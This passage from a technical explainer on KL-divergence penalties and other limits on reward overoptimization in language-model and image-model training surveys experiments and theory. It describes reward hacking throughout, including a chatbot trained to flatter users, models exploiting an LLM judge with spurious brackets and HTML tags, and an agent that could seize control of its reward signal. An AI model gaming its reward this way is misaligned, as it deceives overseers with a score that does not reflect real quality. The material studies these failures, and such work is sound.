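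A test of this explanation gave every prompt its own copy of the network. This almost eliminated the effect of sharing a wrong answer across prompts. The separate copies reached 95.9% accuracy even when the same wrong answer was accepted for every prompt.

The direction of the change also depends on where the base policy already makes each mistake. If it produces a wrong answer mainly on prompts where the verifier accepts it, training on few other prompts makes that answer less likely. To test how this affects verifier repairs, Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of accepted wrong answers. One removed an answer accepted on every prompt, and the other removed answers that were each accepted on a single prompt.

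After training, the first repair gave 98.7% accuracy and the second 90.9%. Tripling the learning rate widened the gap to 38 percentage points. The verifier accepted at least 97.3% of answers in every case, so its score wouldn't have revealed the problem.

A KL penalty pulls the policy back toward the base policy's mix of honest answers and exploits. This helps if training would have made the mix worse, but it can do harm if training would have improved it. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one prompt, training with no penalty reduced exploits and reached 97.8% accuracy. A penalty coefficient of 0.3 restored the base policy's mix, and accuracy fell to 82.1%.

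If we pool accepted answers from all prompts, the share of exploits can rise even when the odds within each prompt stay fixed, because training increases the number of accepted answers more on some prompts than on others. In this setup, that effect alone added 5.7 percentage points to the pooled share.

The network had only about 100,000 parameters and gave two-digit answers, and the researchers planted the exploits themselves. The results show that shared parameters can move a policy away from the base odds in either direction, but they don't show which direction is more common in large language models.

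### When the reference moves

Developers usually train a chatbot in several stages, and some replace the reference policy within a stage. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model whose developers replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, explains that this can help because, in long training runs, the KL penalty came to dominate the objective and the policy's updates shrank. The NVIDIA team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in eight successive runs and reset the reference when scores on held-out problems fell or stopped improving. Scores recovered after the first reset, when the only other change was restarting the optimizer. The team did this at every reset, so the benefit may not have come from the new reference alone.

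The logged divergence restarts from zero at each reset, so it can greatly understate how far a policy has moved. After training, the toy chatbot gives flattering answers 56% of the time and is 2.3 nats from its base policy. If we make this chatbot the new reference and train it again with the same reward model and β, it gives flattering answers 97% of the time. The divergence logged in the second round is less than 0.5 nats, but the policy is now 4.4 nats from the original base.

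In general, every round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again. After k rounds the policy is

$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}$$

which is the tilted policy for a single round with the penalty coefficient β/k. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) derives this result for repeated training on a model's own weighted samples. If proxy scores are normally distributed, the KL divergence from the original policy grows with the square of k.

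| Rounds | Divergence logged in each round, in nats | Sum of the logs | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 64 |

The policy's KL divergence from the original grows more slowly if the rounds push in different directions, and some rewards cap it. With a pass-or-fail verifier that accepts 10% of the base policy's answers, the ideal policy never gets more than 2.3 nats from the original, however many times the reference is reset. The penalty alone sets no such cap. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) points out that a fixed reference keeps the policy in a region around its starting point, while a moving one limits only the size of each step.

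Resets can nevertheless improve true reward. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained models to summarize Reddit posts and used a larger reward model as the gold standard. Resets raised a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. They also helped two of the other three models and made almost no difference to the fourth.

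In theory, a run with resets should end at the same policy as a single run with a weaker penalty. Ackermann and colleagues found that the two reached similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. No fixed penalty strength gave as good a trade-off between gold reward and KL divergence from the original policy as resets did. Gradually weakening the penalty while keeping the reference fixed helped, but not as much.

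They suggest that training for a long time between resets leads the policy to regions where small changes in its parameters barely affect the reward, and that the reward model is more accurate there. Their measurements fit this explanation. But they also put the KL term in the training loss, and the estimator that GRPO normally uses there has the wrong gradient, so the two kinds of run may not have been optimizing toward the same policy. On a second dataset, of general instructions, resets did slightly better than an ordinary KL penalty for one model size and worse for two.

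Resetting the reference policy is riskier once a policy has begun to exploit its reward model, because the bad behavior becomes part of the new reference. In the four-round experiments by Wolf and colleagues, runs that continued from the latest policy began each later round already far from the original policy. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting and final policies led to steady improvement, but it couldn't recover runs that had become badly overoptimized.

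Developers who reset the reference can keep a copy of the original policy and log the divergence from both. Which figure is more useful depends on what they want to know. To judge whether a reward model is still reliable, it is best to measure from the policy that generated the responses it was trained on, which may be recent if the reward model has been retrained. The policy that went through earlier safety tests is the best reference for judging whether those tests still apply.

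## Does penalizing KL during training prevent overoptimization?

A KL penalty often reduces overoptimization, but in the best-known test it helped no more than stopping training earlier would have. Later experiments suggest that a penalty sometimes helps more than early stopping, mainly when the reward is easy to exploit. When the reward is reliable, a penalty can lower accuracy.

### Distance from the base and distance per update

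KL divergence has three uses in training. Developers can measure how far the policy has moved from the base policy, or they can subtract a penalty for that distance from the reward. They can also limit how far each update moves the policy from its most recent version, a constraint called a trust region. PPO approximates a trust region by clipping. Once an update has changed a token's probability by more than a set percentage, typically 20%, moving it further in that direction no longer improves the objective. GRPO clips in the same way and, in its original form, also penalizes distance from a reference policy.

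A trust region limits how far the policy can move in each update, but not how far it can move over a whole training run. If every update raised the probability of some action by 20%, 76 updates would take it from one in a million to near certainty, and training runs can last for thousands of updates. Slower movement may still help. Gao and colleagues noted that PPO's built-in limit made the KL divergence from the base policy grow much more slowly. The limit also seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, though they didn't know why.

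An essay on the AI Alignment Forum, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, asks whether limits like these explain why language models rarely find the bizarre solutions that game-playing systems of the 2010s often found. Its example is a device that blows up a burning building when asked to get your mother out. The essay reviews training objectives from 1992 to 2024 and finds a trend toward limiting how much each update changes the probabilities of actions. A model trained this way should rarely do something drastic unless similar strategies have already worked for it. According to the essay, this lowers the risk without removing it, and limiting changes in outcomes would be better than limiting changes in actions.

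Most of the methods in that history limit distance from a recent policy, so they don't keep a model near a known good base. (The essay includes DPO in this group, but DPO normally measures distance from a fixed base policy.) The argument gives some reason to expect fewer sudden jumps to untried strategies. It gives much less reason to expect protection against an exploit that the model finds by chance in training and then repeats, because small updates can make that exploit common.

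One commenter on the essay doubted that even a KL penalty does much to restrain long-term plans. The commenter thought it mostly works from sentence to sentence, keeping the text natural, so a model can still write beautiful paragraphs that lead naturally to blatant reward hacking. The earlier silent-teacher experiment supports this, because a modest KL budget didn't stop the agent from adopting a bad long-term strategy.

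### The 2022 penalty experiment

Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty by training a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against a reward model of the same size, using several penalty strengths. With a penalty, the gold reward leveled off earlier in training. But the penalty made no measurable difference to the gold reward the policy achieved at a given KL divergence, so they described its effect as "akin to early stopping".

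In the earlier illustration with invented coefficients, gold reward under reinforcement learning peaks at 0.90 when the KL divergence is 20 nats and falls to 0.83 by 40 nats. A penalty that makes the policy settle at 20 nats instead of 40 would raise the final gold reward by 0.07, but stopping an unpenalized run at 20 nats would give the same gain.

The penalty raised the proxy reward at any given KL divergence. This makes sense because a penalty discourages changes that increase the divergence without raising the proxy reward. But the gold reward at a given divergence did not rise, so the gap between the two rewards grew. A developer who could see only the proxy reward and the KL divergence would have wrongly concluded that the penalized policy was better. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning experiments because it widened the gap.

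They also warned of some evidence that the result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters", the settings that developers choose before training. They mostly used default PPO settings and tested the penalty on only one policy size and one reward model size. PPO's clipping was also active in every run, which may have reduced the penalty's effect.

### How to tell a penalty from early stopping

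A good way to test whether a KL penalty prevents overoptimization is to compare penalized and unpenalized policies at the same KL divergence from the same base policy and check whether the penalized one has a higher true reward. Comparing them after the same number of training steps isn't enough, because the penalized policy has usually moved less from the base policy. Comparing them at the same proxy reward is also informative, since early stopping normally gives up some proxy reward.

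If researchers try ten penalty strengths and report the best, they should choose the unpenalized run's stopping point just as carefully so that the comparison is fair. They should measure true reward with an evaluator that wasn't used in training, and repeat the runs with different random seeds. They also need to check that the penalty has the correct gradient, because the version commonly used in GRPO does not, as explained earlier.

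*NormGuard* (2026) is a good model for testing whether a restraint does more than slow training, although the restraint it studies is not a KL penalty. Its method limits growth in the size of an image generator's internal predictions. Stopping an ordinary run early did not account for the method's improvement. The method also improved the quality score at every strength of KL penalty tested with it.

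### Tests with language models

Ackermann and colleagues trained small Qwen models on grade-school math problems. In some runs, a program set the reward by checking the answer and its format. In others, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model was given the correct answer and graded each response from 1 to 5. The researchers compared training with a KL penalty, with gradient regularization, and with neither. Gradient regularization steers training toward regions where small changes in the parameters barely affect the reward. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

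| Reward | Policy size | Before training | No restraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language model | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When the program provided the reward, the penalty lowered the smaller policy's accuracy by about eight percentage points and barely changed the larger one's. The smaller policy started at 3% accuracy, so it probably had to move further from its base policy to do well. When the language model was the judge, the larger policy collapsed without a penalty and improved a lot with one. The smaller policy's gain of 3.5 points is weak evidence because it is about as large as the variation between runs.

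The smaller policy learned to exploit the judge with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. Its true accuracy peaked early in the run without the KL penalty, so stopping then would have avoided some of the loss. These results show that a penalty can prevent a collapse, but they don't rule out that early stopping could too.

A second experiment by Ackermann and colleagues comes closer to a fair test. They trained models to follow general instructions, using GPT-4.1 Nano both to supply the preferences and to judge the results, and stopped each run early based on its win rate during training. The KL penalty still raised the final win rate from 12.8% to 16.9% for a 0.5-billion-parameter model, from 21.7% to 27.6% at 1.5 billion and from 44.2% to 52.8% at 3 billion, which suggests that it did more than end training sooner. But they tuned the penalty strength for each model size, while the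 unpenalized run had no such setting to tune, and they didn't compare the policies at equal KL divergence.

Reference resets outperformed every fixed penalty, as described earlier, which is also hard to explain if the penalty acts only as early stopping. The gold reward in those runs depended on the path training took as well as how far it moved the policy.

A penalty can also do harm by keeping a policy close to a bad starting mix of behavior, as it did in the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains more generally that the penalty depends only on the policy and the reference, not on which accepted answers are correct, so it limits how much the policy changes but not in which direction.

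The same paper notes that a penalty does guarantee little reward hacking if both the base policy's rate of hacking and the KL divergence are very small. By the two-outcome bound from earlier, if the base policy hacks its reward once in 1,000 responses, guaranteeing a rate below 1% requires a KL limit of about 0.014 nats. Training that improves a model substantially will nearly always exceed that limit.

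Better rewards may make the penalty unnecessary. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tests CALIF, a method that trains models to obey constraints that a program can check. With the KL penalty set to zero, the model still satisfied more constraints than its base policy and largely kept the quality of its responses. However, CALIF calculates the reward using the base policy's response to the request without the constraints, so the base policy still restrains training through the reward.

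### Tests with image generators

Image generators are useful for studying overoptimization because researchers can train on one score and check the pictures with several others. These models start from random noise and turn it into a picture over a series of steps. In the training method used here, each step draws from a normal distribution, and the trained and base policies have the same variance s² but different means μ and μ₀. The KL divergence of a step therefore has an exact formula:

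$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\lVert \mu-\mu_0\rVert^2}{2s^2}$$

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Flow-GRPO* to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The model's accuracy on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the right objects in the right colors and places, rose from 63% to 95%. They reported that a KL penalty was "not empirically equivalent to early stopping". Training with a well-chosen penalty preserved image quality and reached the same high reward as training without one, though it took longer. When they trained on a model of human preferences instead, image quality did not decline without a penalty, but the pictures lost their variety.

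This appears to contradict the 2022 result for language models. But the comparison is at equal proxy reward, and Gao and colleagues found that a penalty reduced the KL divergence needed to reach a given proxy reward. If image quality depends mainly on distance from the base policy, a penalized image generator could produce better images at the same reward even if the penalty didn't change quality at a given divergence. Stopping early would still be worse for a developer who wants the full reward.

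*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared a uniform penalty with a more selective one on the same image model. The table shows results after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval. HPSv3 is a model of human preferences that was not used in training.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| Uniform penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
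| GARDO without its diversity bonus | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| Full GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

The uniform penalty preserved image quality and variety, but its GenEval score was 13 points lower than the unpenalized run's. Early stopping might have worked as well as the penalty, because an unpenalized run stopped at a GenEval score of 0.81 might have looked just as good. The GARDO runs are more informative because they match the unpenalized run's GenEval score and produce much better images.

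GARDO applies the KL penalty to only about a tenth of the images in each batch. These are images that the proxy ranks much higher than two other reward models do, on the theory that those scores are the least trustworthy. GARDO also resets the reference policy when the KL divergence passes a threshold, or after a set number of steps. The full version gives extra reward to good images that differ from the rest.

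The improvement could come from any of these parts, so it doesn't show what a plain KL penalty does. Two of the paper's supposedly unseen quality scores also come from models used to select which images to penalize. HPSv3 isn't used in that selection. Full GARDO reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, since its images still scored slightly worse on HPSv3 than the base model's.

Penalties can also prevent a model from learning something new. He and colleagues trained the model to draw one to nine objects and then asked for ten, which the base model managed only 1% of the time. Success rose to 28% without a penalty but only to 9% with a uniform penalty coefficient of 0.04. With a coefficient of 0.01 it reached 27%, so a light penalty barely lowered success on this test, although it did reduce accuracy on the numbers used in training.

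Penalties also helped in other image experiments. In *dFlowGRPO* (2026), a penalty reduced reward hacking and improved most of the scores that training didn't target. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) added a moderate penalty to a method that already limited each update with a trust region. The penalty still reduced hacking early in training and improved the final result on a newer version of GenEval, without lowering any of the individual rewards.

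But better limits on each update can help alone. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that Flow-GRPO quickly became overoptimized: its gold score fell as its proxy score rose. With corrected clipping, the gold score stayed stable at a comparable proxy score. This fits Gao and colleagues' puzzling observation that PPO's own limit seemed to work better than a KL penalty.

Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) found in *iADD* that a KL penalty reduced reward hacking, but that their method performed best without one. The method first trains only a few of the steps that turn noise into a picture, then gradually adds more. It also drops unpromising partial pictures and makes several versions of promising ones. To separate reward from diversity, they compared methods' diversity at a fixed reward and their reward at a fixed diversity.

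That is a better design than comparing methods after equal training time. But both the reward and the diversity score came from CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, so a policy could score well on both by exploiting CLIP's errors. Forty people also compared pictures from the main methods and preferred iADD's, but that study left out the versions with KL penalties.

### What developers do now

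The KL penalty remains standard when the reward comes from a model of human preferences, but many developers of reasoning models have dropped it. Ackermann and colleagues cite the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples from 2025. DAPO, a widely used 2025 recipe for training reasoning models, also omits the penalty. Its developers argued that a model learning to reason at length will move far from its starting point anyway, so there is little reason to restrain it.

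| Recipe | Penalty on distance from a reference | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | None | Long reasoning requires a large change |
| GLM-4.5 and Olmo | None | Allows more movement from the base |
| Kimi | Kept | Stable training |
| ProRL | Kept, with resets | Stops the penalty from dominating the objective |

Dropping the KL penalty is easier to justify when a program checks the answers. A reward model becomes unreliable on responses unlike its training data, but a program that checks sums stays accurate however far the policy moves. The justification is weaker for agents, whose success is often harder to check. Even with exact checks, training can make a model worse on some problems. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a model on competition mathematics with no KL penalty or other restraint, its accuracy on the hardest group of questions fell from 15.2% to 14.3% after step 250, while accuracy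 on the easiest group rose slightly.

Another reason to drop the penalty is that it takes extra compute, since the reference model must run on every response. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, found that training without a penalty saved time and preserved accuracy on reasoning tasks. They used models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and fairly short runs. They also say that controlled comparisons of penalty-free training are still largely absent.

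Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) also restrained their models. It freezes a model's weights and trains only a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction's rank sets how many independent directions it can change. Rottman and colleagues found that policies moved further from the reference as the rank increased, and that full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, did not provide the same restraint.

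They also proved an upper bound on the KL divergence that grows slowly with rank, but only for a one-layer network. For a weight matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, raising the rank from 1 to 64 increases the main rank-dependent factor by about a third. LoRA also doesn't reliably prevent reward hacking. In the GARDO experiments, the image model trained without a penalty still produced much worse pictures, even though it used adapters of rank 32.

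Developers who keep a penalty have mostly stopped steering it toward a fixed KL target, judging by two popular open tools. The RLHF Book's lecture on regularization traces the older approach to OpenAI code from 2019, which adjusted the penalty coefficient after each step:

$$\beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+K_\beta\, e_t),\qquad e_t=\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}-D_{\text{target}}}{D_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right)$$

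Here K_β sets how quickly the coefficient responds. If the target is 10 nats, K_β is 0.1 and the policy is at 15 nats, the relative error is 0.5, which the formula caps at 0.2, so the coefficient rises by 2%. It keeps rising until the policy comes back toward the target. The training library TRL has since deleted its adaptive controller, and another library, open-instruct, uses a fixed coefficient of 0.05, which doesn't hold the policy to any particular KL budget.

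### Forgetting is a different harm

Developers may also want a KL penalty to preserve a model's existing skills, which is a separate goal from preventing overoptimization. A chatbot can learn to flatter its users without getting worse at chemistry, and a model trained on a perfect reward for one task can still get worse at others.

KL divergence predicts forgetting fairly well across training methods. Shenfeld and colleagues measured it only on prompts from the new task, so a developer can estimate forgetting without testing all of a model's old skills. Reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the base policy even without a KL penalty, which weakens the case for adding one to limit forgetting.

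The likely explanation is that reinforcement learning makes the successful examples of the model's own output more common, while supervised fine-tuning pulls the model toward answers it might never have given. Lambert describes a navigation test in which, after training, researchers changed how directions were expressed. Accuracy on the changed version was 80.8% before training. Reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%, and supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%.

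The usual penalty is also not ideal for preventing forgetting, because it averages over the trained policy's responses, while Shenfeld and colleagues averaged over the base policy's. Suppose 1% of the base policy's responses use a certain skill and training eliminates them. If the other responses keep their relative probabilities, the usual KL divergence is only 0.01 nats, but the KL divergence averaged over the base policy's responses is infinite.

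## What other measures of applied optimization have been proposed?

KL divergence can stay small even when one harmful response becomes tens of thousands of times more likely. Most alternatives also measure distance from the base policy, but they treat large probability ratios differently. Developers also use simpler limits that don't compare policies, such as a cap on the number of samples, training steps or prompt edits.

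### Four distances compared

Write w for a response's new probability divided by its old one. KL divergence is the average of log w over the optimized policy's responses, and the chi-squared divergence is the average of w itself, minus one:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[w] - 1$$

The largest probability ratio is the highest value of w for any response. The table also gives total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any set of responses.

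| Policy | KL, in nats | Chi-squared | Largest ratio | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of the base policy's responses | 4.6 | 99 | 100 | 0.99 |
| Best-of-64 | 3.2 | 31 | 64 | 0.92 |
| Toy chatbot after training | 2.3 | 31 | 56 | 0.74 |
| One-in-a-million act raised to 9.5% | 1.0 | 9,000 | 95,000 | 0.095 |

The policy in the last row is the closest to its base by KL divergence and total variation, but by far the most distant by the other two measures. A developer worried about rare disasters would want a measure that ranks this policy as the most heavily optimized.

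A limit on chi-squared divergence (χ²) controls rare acts better than a KL limit does, but not as well as a cap on the largest ratio of optimized to base probability. If the base policy commits an act with probability p, the optimized policy's probability can be at most p plus the square root of p(1 − p)χ². Keeping the best 37% of responses gives a KL divergence of 1 nat and a chi-squared divergence of 1.7. The probability of a one-in-a-million act can rise to 0.13% under a chi-squared limit of 1.7, compared with 9.5% under a KL limit of 1 nat.

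Chi-squared divergence is harder to estimate than KL divergence. With normally distributed scores, a tilted policy at a KL divergence of 10 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 485 million, and half of that comes from responses that appear about four times in a million samples.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 across the states and actions that the base policy visits. For example, the designer of a traffic system might reward average speed because, when people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The paper defines reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and ending up with a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy. In its traffic simulator, self-driving cars learned to stop on the highway on-ramp forever,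 which kept traffic on the highway fast but gave the cars stuck behind them endless commutes.

The theory uses a policy's occupancy measure, which is the share of time it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less. Let μ and μ₀ be the occupancy measures of the optimized and base policies. Let G and Ĝ be the gains in true and proxy reward over the base policy, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. The main theorem is

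$$G \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\hat G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu\,\|\,\mu_0)}\right)$$

The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The proxy minus r times the true reward then has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from μ₀ to μ can change the mean of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times the square root of χ². So Ĝ − rG is at most √((1 − r²)χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem. The proof doesn't require the proxy's error to be independent of the true reward.

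Developers can therefore maximize the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to the square root of χ². The bound is zero at the base policy, so a policy that maximizes it can't have a lower true reward than the base, though it may not have a higher one either. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any r between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero.

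Even when the bound is positive, it covers only a small amount of optimization. For a tilted policy with jointly normal rewards, it stays above zero up to 1.4 nats if the correlation r is 0.9, 0.6 nats if r is 0.7 and 0.3 nats if r is 0.5, even though the true reward keeps rising without limit. The bound is this loose because it also has to hold for the worst proxy with the same correlation.

Because r depends only on the base policy's behavior, a developer can estimate it by having experts judge ordinary outputs. If a learned reward model's mean squared error is at most 10% of the true reward's variance, r must be at least 0.9.

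### Similar actions, different states

An ordinary KL penalty compares the two policies' actions in each state. Over a long task, small differences in actions can add up to very different states. One environment in *Correlated Proxies* simulates a patient with type 1 diabetes. The policy chooses insulin doses, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. One policy usually gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy, but the patient's typical glucose levels were far outside the healthy range.

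For a simpler example, suppose a system starts in a good state, and at each step the base policy has a 1% chance of taking an action that moves it permanently to a bad state. An optimized policy raises this chance to 2%. The KL divergence between the two policies' actions is only 0.004 nats per step in the good state and zero in the bad one. If each step counts 99% as much as the one before, the optimized policy increases the share of time spent in the bad state from 50% to 66%. Laidlaw and colleagues use an environment of this kind to prove that a penalty on the average action divergence cannot guarantee an improvement in true reward. This holds for KL, chi-squared and a wide family of related divergences, however the penalty is scaled.

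The theorem concerns the average divergence per step, but limiting the total would work better. In the example, the discounted total is 0.13 nats, and the KL divergence between two occupancy measures cannot exceed that total. This fits Cohen and colleagues' earlier advice to limit total KL divergence instead of KL per token.

The action divergence and the occupancy divergence are equal for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, because its response doesn't lead to any further states. They can differ for agents that use tools, because tool results are unpredictable and several routes can lead to the same state.

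### Results in five environments

Nobody can calculate occupancy measures exactly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the optimized policy's states and actions from the base policy's. The network's output estimates log w, which they use to calculate the penalty.

They tested penalties in five environments: glucose control, traffic, a pandemic simulator with a proxy that ignores the political damage from lockdowns, a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes, and chatbot training with a large reward model as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty strength. The glucose and traffic figures are in thousands, and higher is better in every environment.

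| Training | Glucose | Traffic | Pandemic | Tomatoes | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −2.28 | −12.26 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | −57.38 | −29.57 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL between actions | −73.4 | −1.33 | −12.20 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared between actions | −74.8 | −1.29 | −12.29 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL between occupancy measures | −48.9 | −1.25 | −11.73 | 6.86 | – |
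| Chi-squared between occupancy measures | −47.6 | −1.15 | −11.17 | 9.17 | – |

In glucose control, penalizing action divergence prevented a collapse but did not improve on the base policy. Penalizing occupancy divergence came close to the −43.4 of a policy trained on the true reward. Nearly all of this gain came from comparing occupancy measures rather than actions, since KL did almost as well as chi-squared. The choice of divergence mattered much more in the tomato grid.

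Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best penalty strengths by looking at the true reward, which developers usually can't do at scale. But the occupancy and chi-squared penalties also tended to work over a wider range of strengths, so they should be easier to tune without the true reward.

The chatbot result is much weaker evidence for chi-squared. Chi-squared's advantage over KL was 0.13, about half the standard deviation of the KL runs. When GPT-4o mini compared the trained chatbots with the base policy, the median win rates were 52.8% for chi-squared and 51.5% for KL. The methods differed more in reliability, as the worst chi-squared run won 52.0% of comparisons and the worst KL run won 11.9%.

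That comparison may also be unfair because the researchers put the k3 estimator of KL in the training loss, where its gradient is wrong. Chi-squared may therefore have outperformed a faulty version of the KL penalty.

Their method also departs from the theorem in practice. To keep training stable, they cap the penalty and drop the highest and lowest 1% of values when estimating the chi-squared divergence. An exploit that takes up less than 1% of the policy's time could fall entirely within the values they drop.

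### Heavy tails again

One objection to the occupancy version of KL is that it still has KL's weakness with heavy-tailed rewards if an agent can reliably reach rare states with enormous proxy rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for chi-squared because its penalty grows exponentially with log w, while KL's grows only linearly.

In the earlier example, where the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t², a policy could get the same mean reward with less and less KL divergence by making its exploits rarer and more extreme. The chi-squared divergence, however, stays at about 100.

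A chi-squared penalty tolerates much heavier reward tails than a KL penalty does, but not all heavy tails. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy can raise the expected reward by at most the reward's standard deviation under the base policy times the square root of χ². This bound is useful only if the standard deviation is finite. If the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, the standard deviation is finite and the bound limits the gain, even though a KL penalty would fail. If the probability is 1/t^1.5, the standard deviation is infinite, and a policy can achieve the same gain with less chi-squared divergence by using rarer, more extreme exploits.

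### A guarantee for training on preferences

Reward models learn from the base policy's responses, so their errors are usually smallest there. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use chi-squared divergence to determine how far this accuracy carries over to another policy. They define a policy's coverage coefficient C as its average value of w, which is χ² + 1. If the reward model's mean squared error under the base policy is ε², then

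$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,|\text{error}|\,\big] \le \sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

In the toy chatbot, flattering answers make up 1% of the base policy's output and the reward model overrates them by 2 points, so ε is 0.2. After training, C is 32.3, the bound is 1.14, and the actual average error is 1.12. The earlier bound based on KL divergence is above 2, the largest possible error.

The training method χPO changes one line of DPO, replacing log w with w + log w, where w is the probability ratio. This amounts to penalizing both the chi-squared and the KL divergence. The chi-squared term provides the robustness, and the KL term is needed for the derivation.

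The guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy that the developer might have wanted. With N preference comparisons and a well-chosen β, the shortfall in true reward is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{\star}}{N}}$$

where C* is the other policy's coverage coefficient. The trained policy therefore does nearly as well as any policy whose responses are reasonably common in the data. The base policy has a coefficient of 1, so with enough data the result can't be much worse than the base. For DPO, the corresponding guarantee depends on the worst coverage among all the policies that training could have produced.

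The result has some large constants, including a factor that grows as e^{2R}, where R is the range of the true reward. This factor is about 22,000 when R is 5. Huang and colleagues attribute it to the standard model of preferences, under which people almost always choose the better of two very unequal responses, so their choices provide little information about the size of the gap. The best β also depends on C*, which the developer doesn't know.

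The paper illustrates the advantage with four possible responses. A safe answer has base probability 1/2 and a true reward of 0.5. A good answer and a bad one are both so rare that none of the N comparisons includes either. Their true rewards are 1 and 0, but the reward model happens to reverse them. All other responses have zero reward. The table shows the results for N = 100, where the good and bad answers each have a base probability of 0.5% and the base policy's true reward is 0.26.

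| β | True reward with a KL penalty | True reward with a chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.47 |

With a KL penalty, a moderate mistake in β makes the policy give the bad answer almost every time, while with a chi-squared penalty the policy stays close to 0.5, the most anyone could safely aim for with this data. The KL penalty does fairly well here when β is near 0.2, but it fails at every β in a more elaborate example in the paper.

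### The largest ratio

Capping the ratio of any output's probability under the optimized policy to its probability under the base policy gives the simplest guarantee. If the cap is m, the average amount of any harm is at most m times what it was under the base policy, as with a quantilizer.

Sampling can't establish m, the largest ratio of a response's probability under the optimized policy to its probability under the base policy. The response with that ratio may never appear in the sample, so the highest observed ratio is only a lower bound. To guarantee a limit on m, developers therefore need a method that caps it by design, as quantilizers and best-of-n do. With rewards between 0 and R and a penalty coefficient β, the penalty behind χPO limits m to roughly 1 + R/β, while a KL penalty allows up to about e^{R/β}. When R is 1 and β is 0.1, these limits are about 11 and 22,000.

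A cap on each token's ratio is a poor substitute because the ratios multiply across the response. A limit of 1.2 per token allows a 100-token response to become 83 million times as likely.

A tight cap on m also blocks useful changes. If the base policy solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, a cap of 100 keeps the optimized policy's success rate at or below 10%, even if the reward is perfect.

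### Why total variation does worse

A limit on total variation distance restricts how much probability a policy can move, but not which actions gain it. Cohen and colleagues prove that if an agent maximizes its reward under such a limit, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely than under the base policy, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of a trusted person.

Under a limit on total variation distance, moving 1% of the probability uses the same amount of the budget wherever it goes, so the best strategy is to take that 1% from the lowest-scoring behavior and give it all to the highest-scoring behavior. If the surest way to get reward is to seize control of the reward signal, an agent with a limit of 0.01 will do so 1% of the time, even if the base policy never would. By contrast, any finite KL budget rules out acts that are impossible under the base policy.

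A total variation limit caps how often a bad act can happen, since no act's probability can rise by more than the limit. But to keep the probability of a catastrophe below one in a million, a developer would have to set the limit below one in a million, which would leave almost no room to improve on the base policy.

### Counting candidates

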